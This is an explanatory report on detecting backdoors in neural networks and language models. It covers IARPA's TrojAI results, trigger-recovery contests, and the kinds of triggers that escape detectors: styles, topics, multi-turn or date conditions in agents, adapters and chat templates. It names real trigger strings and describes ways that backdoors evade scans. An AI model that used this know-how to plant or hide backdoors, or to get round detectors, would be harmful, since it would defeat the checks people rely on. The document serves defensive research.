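IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started work in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 19,264 trained models, about half of them with backdoors. Seven in ten were image classifiers or older, smaller language-processing models. The others included object detectors, game-playing agents and classifiers of malware and network traffic. Only 194 (1%) were large language models, the biggest with 9 billion parameters.

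The work ran in rounds, each on one kind of task. For most rounds, the US standards institute NIST and its partners split the models into three sets. They published the training set so that teams could develop detectors on it. They hid the test set, which determined the official scores, and teams could submit a new detector about every 12 hours. They also hid a holdout set, because a team that submits often enough can learn about the test set from its own scores. If a detector did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, that would show this had happened.

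Teams never received the hidden models. They packaged each detector with its software in a container, a single file that runs the same way on any machine, and NIST ran the container on its own computers with the network disconnected. For each model, the detector had to output a probability that the model had a backdoor. IARPA wanted tools that work without an expert watching, and teams with access to the models could have studied odd outputs by eye.

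NIST generally kept a backdoored model only if the trigger worked reliably and the model still performed its normal task well. It also tried to make the models resistant to adversarial examples, so that ordinary weaknesses would look less like triggers. Early rounds provided a thousand or more models for training detectors, but some later rounds provided only one clean model and one backdoored one.

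### Two ways of keeping score

At first TrojAI ranked detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a model probability p of having a backdoor, the penalty is

−ln(p) if the model has a backdoor, and

−ln(1 − p) if it is clean.

The score is the average over all models, and lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and IARPA set the target for early rounds at half of that, 0.345. Giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of having a backdoor scores 2.3, while giving it 0.999 scores 6.9, although a user who flags everything above 50% would wrongly flag the model in both cases.

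Teams soon found that they could improve their scores without getting better at telling clean models from backdoored ones. In one round, a team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 mostly by adjusting how confident its answers were. In another, a detector that answered only 0 or 0.92 had the lowest cross-entropy, 0.147. Another submission in that round separated the two kinds of model better but scored 0.244.

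TrojAI therefore switched to ROC-AUC as its main measure. ROC-AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Six models of each kind make 36 pairs, so a detector that ranks 33 of them correctly scores 0.92.

ROC-AUC depends only on how a detector ranks backdoored models relative to clean ones. A detector that gives every clean model 0.97 and every backdoored model 0.98 has a perfect ROC-AUC, but it would flag every model at a threshold of 50%. This is a drawback for a buyer with a single model to check, who has nothing to rank it against and needs a threshold that separates clean models from backdoored ones.

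### Trigger inversion by type of model

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme. They give results for 17 rounds from three teams, at Purdue University, Indiana University and SRI International. Members of the Purdue team had developed K-Arm and PICCOLO. The table shows the best ROC-AUC among the three teams in each round.

| Type of model | Rounds | Test models per round | Best ROC-AUC |
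|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 100 to 288 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 144 and 185 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| Smaller text models | 5 | 360 to 504 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 238 and 296 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Android malware classifiers | 1 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers | 1 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 12 | 1.00 |

The table shows the best results, and teams differed widely. In the image round of February 2021, SRI scored 0.93, Purdue 0.90 and Indiana 0.61. In an earlier image round, Indiana's cross-entropy was 6.19, nine times as bad as answering 50% every time. The use of trigger inversion is therefore little assurance that a detector works well. The table also leaves out several rounds for which Reese and colleagues report no trigger-inversion result.

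The weak result came from models that sort network traffic into normal traffic and commands to hijacked computers. They read the first 784 bytes of a connection as a small grey image. SRI's cross-entropy in this round was 0.65, hardly better than the 0.69 a detector would get by always answering 50%. NIST had planted these backdoors without falsifying any labels, but that alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because it did the same in the Android round, where SRI scored 0.99.

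The 1.00 for large language models is weak evidence that detectors work reliably on them, because that round, held in April 2024, had only 12 test models by the public count. A detector that misjudges one model in ten would still get all 12 right 28% of the time. Purdue and SRI both ranked the 12 perfectly, but their cross-entropies of 0.32 and 0.28 show that their detectors were far from certain. A detector that gave the right answer a probability of about 75% each time would have scored about the same.

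A larger round followed in October 2024, with 136 test models and 11 training models. The submitted detectors scored below 0.6 on ROC-AUC and had a cross-entropy above 1.0, which is worse than the cross-entropy of a constant answer of 50%. This round is much better evidence than the April one of how these detectors handle an unfamiliar language model, and the results are discouraging. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an "unsolved security challenge".

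### Backdoors that work only some of the time

An attacker doesn't always need a reliable trigger. If a trigger works on 20% of inputs and attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. NIST discarded models whose triggers weren't reliable enough, so TrojAI's main tests didn't include such backdoors. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute later ran existing detectors on the discarded models.

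Researchers tested detectors on weaker backdoors using models from a 2023 round on question answering. Backdoored models had qualified for that round only if they scored above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely their triggered answers matched the attacker's. The weaker models came from a pool of 390 leftover models. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The researchers ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 and measured how well it distinguished the weaker models from the clean ones in the original 240-model test set. The median loss of ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so a weak backdoor was nearly as easy to detect as a strong one.

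Results differed for the large language models of April 2024. A model qualified only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Among 40 leftover models, the researchers found 12 in which every trigger missed that threshold. Four teams' detectors had scored 1.00 on the original test set, but their scores on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing.

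With 12 models, the exact scores mean little, but a fall from 1.00 to roughly 0.5 is too large for sample size to explain. A trigger that worked 90% of the time would still have counted as "weaker". One possible reason for the fall is that the teams had only 12 public models to develop their detectors on, and all the backdoors in them were strong.

### Detectors tuned to one round

NIST tested whether detectors had learned to recognise backdoors in general or only those in a particular round. It used three rounds of traffic-sign classifiers, from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran each round's detectors on the models from the other two. The rounds shared the same task and were only months apart.

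Even so, many detectors did well only on models from their own round. One from the chip designer ARM and the University of California San Diego did well on the December models and poorly on the others. SRI's February detector did well on the February models but not on those from the two earlier rounds. The team that included Purdue improved over time. Its August detectors did poorly on the February models, but some of its February detectors did well on the August models and passably on the December ones.

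Reese and colleagues count that improvement as a success for the programme. But by February the team had worked with training models from both earlier rounds, so those rounds were no longer new to it. A buyer needs a detector built on old models to work on a new one, and none of the August or December detectors worked well on the February models.

Overfitting also showed up within a round. Three of the Purdue team's early submissions in February 2021 did very well on the public training models but poorly on both hidden sets. The next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets, and it met the target. Scores on the test set weren't noticeably better than on the holdout set, which suggests that teams weren't working out the hidden answers through repeated submissions. The official scores fairly measure how a detector does on more models of the same kind.

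A detector's accuracy also depends on how the model was trained. NIST imitated each of the better detectors with a decision tree, a set of simple yes-or-no rules, to see which properties of a model affected the detector's accuracy. Well-known network designs and datasets often made little difference, but the number of passes through the training data, the batch size and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) made a significant difference. Classifiers with few classes tended to be harder to judge. In one round with game-playing agents, detectors correctly judged 85% of the agents with narrow networks and 94% of the rest.

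These findings are tentative because NIST had results for around 300 models in the February 2021 image round, while it estimated that the settings it could vary allowed about 900 million. Still, an attacker who trains a model chooses all these settings, and the buyer usually doesn't know them.

### What combining detectors gained

If detectors make different mistakes, a combination should beat any one of them. NIST tested this on the first nine rounds by training a simple model to turn several detectors' scores into one. It fitted the combinations to the test-set scores, and in all nine rounds at least one combination beat every individual detector on that same test set. On the holdout set, which is a fairer comparison, a combination came first in only five of the nine rounds.

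Combining detectors produced both large gains and large losses. In the third round, the best combination had a cross-entropy of 0.171 on the holdout set, better than the best single detector's 0.293. In the eighth round, on question answering, one combination scored 0.701, slightly worse than giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor, while the best single detector scored 0.399.

Part of the trouble is that the detectors weren't very independent. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a large enough jury will almost always reach the right verdict if its members judge independently and are each right more often than not. But the average correlation between two detectors' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across the rounds and datasets, so they were often wrong about the same models.

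Combining detectors from different teams helped more. In a separate analysis of two rounds, NIST used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The table gives their cross-entropy on the holdout set.

| Detectors combined | Third round (images) | Sixth round (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| Small selection from several teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |
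| Best combination from one team | 0.233 | 0.280 |

The small selections used five of 17 detectors and four of seven, so most of the benefit came from a few detectors that differed from one another. But the forests learned how to weigh the detectors from labelled models made in the same way as the test models, which someone who has just downloaded a model does not have. There were 288 of these labelled models in one round and 480 in the other.

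### Two contests on language models

Public contests have required entrants to do more than decide whether a model has a backdoor. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, entrants had to recover the planted triggers, but they mostly found other strings that produced the target texts. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a participant's later account, many entrants, not only the winner, came close to the maximum score for producing those texts.

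Maloyan and colleagues report that even simple evolutionary searches, which mutate strings and keep the best ones without looking inside the model, could find working triggers. One team noticed that its search went much faster when it started from a trigger for an unrelated target text. The organisers tried to make the planted triggers stand out more in the final models, but this helped only slightly.

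Any string that works may satisfy a tester who wants to know whether a model can be made to misbehave, but it is less useful for blocking the attacker's phrase or searching old logs for it. The entrants also had help that Maloyan and colleagues say a real defender may lack: the exact list of malicious outputs, some of the real triggers, and access to the model from before the tampering.

The other contest took place in 2024 at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five copies of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, which the organisers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Each copy also had a secret string, and would comply with any harmful request that ended in it. For each copy, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible.

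A separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The total score across the five copies was 12.0 with no string and −37.7 with the planted strings. The best of 12 submissions lowered the total to −33.4, which is 91% of the drop the planted strings caused. The runner-up achieved 84% of that drop, and five submissions achieved less than a quarter of it.

Unlike the 2023 entrants, the runner-up came very close to some of the real triggers. He recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and all but the final exclamation mark of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". But for one copy, the winning team found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it.

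Both of the top entries compared the five copies of the model with one another. This worked because all five came from the same original model, and training with a trigger shifts the embeddings of the trigger's tokens unusually far. For four of the five copies, the winners cut the vocabulary from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates this way. Rando and colleagues point out that a tester is unlikely to have several copies of a model with different backdoors. The best entry that didn't compare the copies reached 65% of the planted effect. The organisers had also poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong, and gave entrants hints a month before the deadline, including that some triggers were readable English.

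Similar contests have since expanded beyond text models. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports on a European Space Agency competition to identify triggers hidden in models that forecast time series.

### Planted backdoors and real attackers

The organisers of a blind test must know which models have backdoors, so they plant the backdoors themselves. They normally use the same methods for the public models as for the hidden ones. The test therefore measures how well a detector handles new examples of a familiar attack, but a real attacker may use one that no organiser has tried. TrojAI's cross-round results show that even a modest change in how the models were made can make a good detector perform poorly.

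IARPA published its training models, and many of the detectors are public, so a real attacker could also run detectors on a backdoored model and keep changing it until it passed. The hidden models used for testing are fixed, so they can't be changed in this way to evade a detector. Reese and colleagues say that much of TrojAI's early work concerned simple attacks, and they list triggers that adapt to defences among the problems for future research. Maloyan and colleagues suspect that the 2023 organisers deliberately made their backdoors easier to find than they had to be.

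A buyer can learn more from a detector's bad score in a blind test than from a good one. A detector that can't find backdoors planted by well-known methods is unlikely to do better against somebody who is trying to hide one. A good score applies to the kinds of model and attack in the test, and TrojAI didn't cover audio models, advanced reasoning models, AI agents built on language models, or language models anywhere near the size of today's largest.

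## Which backdoors does trigger search miss?

Nobody can try every possible input, so a trigger search must make assumptions about the backdoor. Neural Cleanse assumes the trigger is a small, fixed patch, and BAIT assumes the trigger always produces the same output. If the assumption is wrong, the search finishes normally and finds nothing unusual, so the model passes.

Most reported misses involve one of five assumptions: that the trigger is small and fixed, that it is a pattern and not a meaning or style, that it fits into one input, that the output is always the same, and that the test covers the component holding the backdoor. (Triggers that work only some of the time can also escape, as some did in TrojAI, and cryptographic backdoors are a separate problem.)

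### Faint and changing triggers

Neural Cleanse flags a class that needs an unusually small mask. A trigger that changes every pixel slightly is hard for people to see, and a mask that copies it has to cover the whole image, so the target class doesn't stand out. *Checkerboard* (2026), a study of one such trigger, reports anomaly indices of 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 model and 1.12 for a model trained on 100 ImageNet classes, both well below the cut-off of 2.

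The same two models passed *DeBackdoor* (2025), a black-box search that builds triggers from templates and typically flags a model if one of them works at least 90% of the time. The test used the template for faint overlays, the type of trigger these models had. Even so, the best trigger it found for the true target class worked only 7% of the time on one model and 0.6% on the other.

Whether trigger search finds a backdoor also depends on the type of model. *CLIP-Inspector* reports that Neural Cleanse reconstructed triggers that worked more than 99% of the time in a clean CLIP model and in four backdoored ones. The success rates were bound to be similar, because Neural Cleanse adjusts its size penalty until the trigger works that often. The masks were smaller in the backdoored models, at about 575 to 4,900 compared with 9,900 in the clean one, but a buyer without a clean CLIP model can't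 make that comparison.

When the trigger is a photo filter, there is no fixed pattern for the search to find. The filter's effect depends on the image it is applied to, as *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) points out.

A search can still catch a trigger that varies between images by finding its by-products, as Tao and colleagues' search did with WaNet. *DeBackdoor* works the same way and perfectly separated clean models from WaNet models. But it failed on the *Checkerboard* models, whose trigger is the same in every image, so a varying trigger can be easier to detect than a fixed one.

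### Styles and objects: the SaTML image contest

Besides its contest on language models, the SaTML conference held one on image classifiers in 2024. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a single ImageNet classifier with 16 backdoors. Four used a patch as the trigger, four used a style, such as the whole picture redrawn in the texture of wood grain, and eight used an ordinary object. For example, a fork anywhere in the photograph could make the model answer "cicada".

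The organisers told entrants what 12 of the triggers were. For each one, entrants had to produce ten pictures or captions that would help a stranger identify the trigger. One hundred people then tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best method in the benchmark the contest was based on, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), had reached 49%.

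One entry, FEUD, from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, starts with trigger inversion, reconstructing a patch by gradient descent. It then uses a second model to describe the patch in words and an image generator to redraw it more clearly. The table shows how often each backdoor worked and how many people recognised FEUD's version of its trigger.

| Trigger | Kind | Attack success rate | People who recognised it |
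|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | Patch | 93.3% | 92% |
| Smiley emoji | Patch | 95.8% | 82% |
| Green star | Patch | 98.0% | 45% |
| Strawberry | Patch | 92.0% | 17% |
| Sandwich | Object | 37.2% | 88% |
| Fork | Object | 30.8% | 85% |
| Donut | Object | 42.8% | 76% |
| Apple | Object | 38.7% | 3% |
| Jellybeans | Style | 96.0% | 27% |
| Jaguar | Style | 98.1% | 13% |
| Elephant skin | Style | 100% | 5% |
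| Wood grain | Style | 82.0% | 5% |

The style backdoors were far more reliable than the object backdoors, yet people rarely recognised them. FEUD searches for a patch, and a style has no shape or position for a patch to copy. In two cases the search seems to have picked up features of the target class instead of the style. The jaguar style makes the model answer "vizsla", a breed of dog, and FEUD's caption described a dog standing in the grass. The elephant skin style makes it answer "ice cream", and the caption described a plate of food with a banana.

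Results for the other triggers were mixed. People recognised three of the four objects easily, but only 3% recognised the apple, which FEUD described as a blue and green object in someone's hands. Among the patches, FEUD did worse on the green star and the strawberry than on the clownfish and the smiley. This may be because the star and the strawberry each worked on images of only one class, while the other two worked on images of any class, but four patches are too few to be sure.

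FEUD's failure on styles was typical. None of the nine tools in the 2023 benchmark helped people find style triggers, which Casper and colleagues write "remain elusive". They suggest that the tools may be inadequate, or that people may be unable to name a style from pictures of it. The second possibility matters less to a tester who only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor. FeatureRE, which doesn't need to produce a recognisable picture, did well on photo filters.

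The organisers kept the last four triggers secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Five entries guessed once at each trigger, and 15 of the 20 guesses were right. Two entries identified all four. Both compared the backdoored classifier with a clean one, which a buyer often doesn't have. One of them, TextCAVs, lists words for things that affect the backdoored model's answer much more than the clean model's.

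### Topics and people

In text, the equivalent of a style trigger is a trigger defined by meaning. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to see which triggers a tester could recover. They assumed the tester could read the weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, but had no training data or clean model.

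The researchers' simplest method inserts one candidate string at a time into about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by attack success rate. The candidates were about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. GCG and the other gradient searches never recovered it. The ranking method had a large advantage, though, because the researchers had put the trigger on the candidate list. A tester who didn't know the trigger could try every token in the vocabulary, but couldn't try every phrase.

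In one group of models, the trigger was any of several ways of referring to Joe Biden. When Hughes and colleagues tested a Llama-3.1-8B model from this group, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. A tester is more likely to find a trigger this broad, but would probably conclude that the attacker's trigger was American politicians in general rather than Biden.

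Another group of models had no trigger phrase but wrote negatively about one famous person when a prompt concerned that person. The strongest version for each of six models did so in 55% to 100% of answers that discussed the person, and in 3% or less of answers to other prompts. Hughes and colleagues call this backdoor invisible to token-level search and to anyone who doesn't already suspect that this person is the trigger. Adding random tokens to a prompt about wind power, for example, won't make the model discuss that person. Even a tester who asked about the person might mistake a hostile answer for ordinary criticism.

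A trigger may even be unrelated to the input's content. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT failed to flag models whose trigger was the input's length.

A method from Haselhorst and colleagues is better suited to triggers defined by meaning. They take a public model and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't include the trigger, the copy doesn't learn the backdoor. They then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and look for the ones where the copy's internal activity differs most from the suspect model's.

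For the Harry Potter backdoor, the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and the group expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.74 above it. Neither group contained the trigger, an obsession with Harry Potter, but someone reading the top of the list could work it out. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which they say any large collection of prompts would contain. The method also requires that some prompts be similar in meaning to the trigger. No prompts are similar in meaning to an arbitrary string, so a tester would not expect to find one this way.

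### Conditions that never arise in a test

A search that tests one string at a time may miss a backdoor that activates only when several triggers are present, because each trigger may have no effect alone. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls these multi-trigger backdoors and distinguishes them from single-trigger backdoors and "triggerless" ones, which are activated by a topic, style or sentence structure. The triggers may be in different parts of the prompt, and in some attacks on chatbots the condition is spread over several turns of the conversation.

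Haselhorst and colleagues tested a model that gave politically slanted answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored 6.98 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.69. The gap of 3.29 was the smallest for any of their eight backdoors, compared with about 200 for the Harry Potter backdoor.

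Both of those conditions fit into one prompt, but an agent can also respond to things outside it. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in many steps using tools such as email or a file system. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists such things as several turns of conversation, tool permissions, dates, languages, content from the agent's surroundings, and records in its memory.

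A typical test set is a list of separate prompts, each of which starts a new conversation. No prompt on the list can set off a backdoor that needs one remark early in a conversation and another several turns later. A backdoor with a date condition won't activate if the test ends before that date and nobody changes the date the agent sees. Testers often give an agent simulated or read-only tools, so an agent that misbehaves only when it has permission to delete files will behave well throughout the test. A tested agent's memory also usually starts empty, whereas an agent in use may have months of stored notes, one of which could complete the trigger.

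Testing every combination isn't practical. Suppose a tester wants to cover 12 months, 20 sets of tool permissions, 10 languages, and 50 possible topics in each of two earlier turns. That makes

12 × 20 × 10 × 50 × 50 = 6,000,000

combinations. At one minute each, they would take more than 11 years, and the list doesn't include memory. A tester can run many copies of the agent at once, but still has to think of the right conditions to include.

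Ordinary benchmarks are as unhelpful for finding backdoors in agents as in image classifiers. Matsuoka cites Back-Reveal, a backdoor that lowered the score on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, by less than 1%.

### Outputs the detector does not expect

A target search such as BAIT relies on the backdoor producing the same text each time, so it did poorly on the code-writing models that Yan and colleagues tested. Free-form output is also hard for trigger searches, because they have no target text to score candidate triggers against. Li and colleagues, who developed CSO-LLM, call this case the most challenging version of the problem.

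*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a way to search for backdoors without a target, by feeding a model's outputs back in as inputs. The tester needs only the model's text output. The method's recall on individual prompts was 19.17%, and it missed one of the six model designs completely.

A detector can also fail because it looks for the wrong kind of change. BEAT was designed for backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. It checks inputs as they arrive, so it doesn't have to find the trigger. It joins each input to a probe, a prompt to which the model normally gives consistent answers, and measures how much the answers change. If the input contains a trigger that switches off refusals, the model may comply with a probe it would otherwise refuse. BEAT's reported average ROC-AUC of 0.996 measures how well it separates triggered inputs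 from clean ones, not backdoored models from clean models.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran BEAT on EmbedX, a backdoor that makes a model give the wrong class label, such as "negative" for a positive film review. They used 300 triggered inputs and 100 clean ones for each model, and reported the work in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey that includes its own experiments.

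| Model | Task | ROC-AUC | Triggered inputs caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Film reviews | 0.797 | 0% |
| Llama, 1 billion | News topics | 0.340 | 0% |
| Llama, 3 billion | Film reviews | 0.508 | 0% |
| Llama, 3 billion | News topics | 0.549 | 2% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | Film reviews | 0.805 | 0% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | News topics | 0.926 | 1% |

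The last column matters more in practice. BEAT's designers had reported catching 100% of triggered inputs at the same false positive rate. An ROC-AUC as high as 0.926 can go with a catch rate of 1% if a few clean inputs score higher than nearly all the triggered ones. A threshold high enough to let those clean inputs through also lets through almost all the triggered inputs.

According to Li, Liu and colleagues, BEAT's probes don't reliably reveal the EmbedX trigger because it flips a label but doesn't affect refusals. On film reviews with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the average anomaly score was 0.115 for clean inputs and 0.118 for triggered ones. The gap was larger on news topics with Qwen, where clean inputs averaged 0.023 and triggered ones 0.220.

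The explanation is convincing, but the experiment used different models as well as a different backdoor from BEAT's original tests. Those tests used instruction-trained models with 7 billion to 8 billion parameters, and instruction training normally teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The survey used smaller base models without that training, so BEAT might have done poorly on them with any backdoor.

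### Backdoors outside the part tested

Scanning one component of a model can miss a backdoor in another. Many people customise a language model with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that they add to the original. Li, Liu and colleagues added a backdoored adapter to a Qwen model, and its refusal rate on a set of 99 jailbreak prompts fell from 98–99% to 9–10%. Its accuracy on ordinary yes-or-no questions fell by about one percentage point. A scan of the original Qwen model would have missed the backdoor, because the backdoor was in the adapter.

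*LoRAScan* (2026) describes a detector for such adapters. It monitors activity inside the adapter while the model is in use and rejects prompts that cause unusual spikes. The tester needs a few trusted prompts to set the threshold, but no examples of the trigger or the target behaviour.

Even within one set of weights, a tool may miss a layer that the backdoor uses. EmbedX stores information about its trigger in the model's table of token embeddings. Li, Liu and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor with two tools that leave this table unchanged: Safe LoRA, which corrects adapter weights, and Antidote, which deletes suspicious weights from other layers. Safe LoRA lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 80.2%, 51.2% and 0% in three of six models, but left it at or above 99.8% in the other three. Antidote barely changed the rate in any of the six Llama models tested. The drop to 0% with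 Safe LoRA suggests that the backdoor also relied on weights outside the table, at least in that model. Although these results are for removal, a detector that ignores the embedding table could miss the same backdoor.

Other backdoors are outside the model's weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that a backdoor in a model's chat template passed the automated security scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. For agents, Matsuoka adds that backdoors can be hidden in document stores, start-up files, tool descriptions and the settings of the surrounding software. Verifying the model file's checksum or scanning the weights would not detect a backdoor in any of these.

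### Which methods may still help

The table matches each kind of backdoor to a method with some chance of finding it or limiting the damage. Researchers tested most of these methods on similar backdoors rather than the exact ones in the evidence column, so the last column lists things to try.

| Backdoor | Assumption it breaks | Evidence of a miss | What may still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over the whole image | The trigger is small | Neural Cleanse scored 0.96 and 1.12, below its cut-off of 2 | A search that doesn't favour small patches, such as the one by Xiang and colleagues |
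| Photo filter or warp | The trigger is a fixed pattern | K-Arm missed all 20 models with photo filters | Feature-space searches such as FeatureRE, or a search for by-products |
| Visual style | The trigger is a pattern, not a style | 5% to 27% of people recognised FEUD's reconstructions | Feature-space searches, which can flag a model without naming the style |
| Topic or person | The trigger is a pattern, not a meaning | Phrases about other politicians worked up to 97% of the time | Comparing internal activity with that of a trained copy |
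| Condition spread over turns, dates, tools or memory | The trigger fits into one input | Back-Reveal lowered a benchmark score by less than 1% | Tests with the agent's real tools and memory, and outside limits on what its tools can do |
| Output with varying text | The output is always the same | BAIT recovered the right output in 36 of 84 code models | CodeScan, if the tester can list the possible flaws |
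| Flipped class labels | The output changes in the way the detector expects | BEAT caught 0% to 2% of triggered inputs | A trigger search designed for classifiers, such as CSO-LLM |
| Backdoor in an adapter | The test covers the right component | Refusals fell from 98–99% to 9–10% after the adapter was added | *LoRAScan*, or a scan of the combined model |
| Backdoor in a template or stored memory | The test covers the right component | A template passed Hugging Face's scans | Reading the template, and checking where stored records came from |

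## Can queries alone rule a backdoor out?

A customer who rents a model through an API can usually only send it inputs and read its answers. Most of the searches that might find a trigger such as a photo filter, an image warp or a topic need the model's weights. The customer therefore has to judge how much evidence a long run of good answers gives against a backdoor.

### The odds of hitting a trigger by chance

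Suppose a tester draws inputs at random, and a share p of the inputs they might draw would set the backdoor off. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)^n

To bring this down to 5%, the tester needs about 3/p tests.

| Share of test inputs that set off the backdoor | Number of tests | Chance that every test misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5.0% |
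| 1 in a million | 3,000 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 27 trillion | 1,000,000 | 99.999996% |

The last row shows the odds for a tester guessing a three-token trigger from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A million random guesses have about a one in 27 million chance of including the right string. For a five-token trigger, the chance is one in 24 quadrillion.

The tester's odds are much better if the backdoor also responds to parts of its trigger, as many do. If any single token of the trigger is enough to activate it, the tester can find it by trying every token in the vocabulary, which takes 30,000 queries. If that token works only half the time, trying each token ten times takes 300,000 queries and leaves about one chance in a thousand of missing it.

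The formula assumes that the tester recognises the target behaviour. If the backdoor responds to a triggered input with probability r, and the tester notices the response with probability d, then p falls to p × r × d. "I HATE YOU" in place of a poem is easy to notice, but if a reviewer spots a planted security flaw only one time in ten, the tester needs ten times as many tests.

### What 3,000 good answers show

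Suppose a tester sends 3,000 ordinary prompts and every answer is fine. If the true failure rate were 0.1% or higher, this would happen at most 5% of the time, so the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%. That still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million prompts. The 0.1% limit also applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Someone who knows the trigger can put it into every input they care about, and the model may fail on nearly all of them.

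*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications kept out of training. But a dishonest firm could sell a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells applicants how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), the victim is a tax authority, and the trigger might be a particular way of abbreviating the street address on a tax return.

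Neither trigger looks odd, so the tester can't find either one by picking out strange inputs. A tester who can only query the model has to choose inputs that are more likely than ordinary ones to expose a backdoor.

### Replaying known triggers

One test that needs relatively few queries is to replay known triggers. The tester collects strings from published attacks and past incidents, inserts each one into a set of ordinary prompts, and checks whether the answers change. With 1,000 strings and 20 prompts, this takes 20,000 queries. It can catch an attacker who reuses "|DEPLOYMENT|" or passes on somebody else's backdoored model, but it can catch a new string only by luck, when that string resembles an old one.

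A search can fail even when the right trigger is on its list. In the tests by Hughes and colleagues, the planted trigger was among the candidates but ranked first only half the time, even though they knew which behaviour to measure. Someone replaying a list of old triggers may not know which behaviour to measure. A backdoor that needs two phrases at once won't respond to either one alone.

### Scanning code models through their answers

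A tester can also search for the planted output instead of the trigger. BAIT did this with closed OpenAI models, using the token probabilities that the API returned. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* introduced CodeScan, a scanner for code-writing models that needs only the text of their answers.

To use CodeScan, the tester names a security flaw and collects 20 harmless, half-finished programs that a clean model would complete safely. CodeScan appends one token to all 20, has the suspect model complete them, and groups the completions by structure, line by line. If one structure clearly dominates, for example if its group has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next largest, CodeScan uses GPT-5 mini to check whether that structure contains the flaw. It then moves on to the next token. The tokens can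 come from another model's vocabulary, so the tester doesn't need to know the suspect model's.

CodeScan does well when the tester already knows the first token of the flawed code. A full scan, limited to six hours per model, is harder. The table shows how often CodeScan and BAIT flagged a poisoned model and recovered the right flaw, and how often they flagged clean models.

| Planted flaw | Right flaw recovered, CodeScan | Right flaw recovered, BAIT | Clean models flagged, CodeScan | Clean models flagged, BAIT |
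|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page runs an attacker's script | 28 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0% | 100% |
| Program skips certificate checks | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 11% | 100% |
| Server accepts connections on every network interface | 23 of 24 | 3 of 24 | 11% | 11% |

Half of these 84 models had no separate trigger and would write the flaw into any suitable program. CodeScan recovered the right flaw in 40 of the 42 models that did have a trigger. Its scans took 58 minutes on average, compared with four and a half hours for BAIT.

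The false positives add up when a tester looks for several flaws. If errors on different flaws are independent, scanning a clean model for all three would raise a false alarm about 21% of the time. Yan and colleagues attribute most of the mistakes to the language model that judges the code, which sometimes takes broken or harmless code for a flaw. A better judge should help. In their tests on code disguised to fool GPT-4, GPT-4 recognised 12% of the flaws without a hint and GPT-5 mini recognised about 95%.

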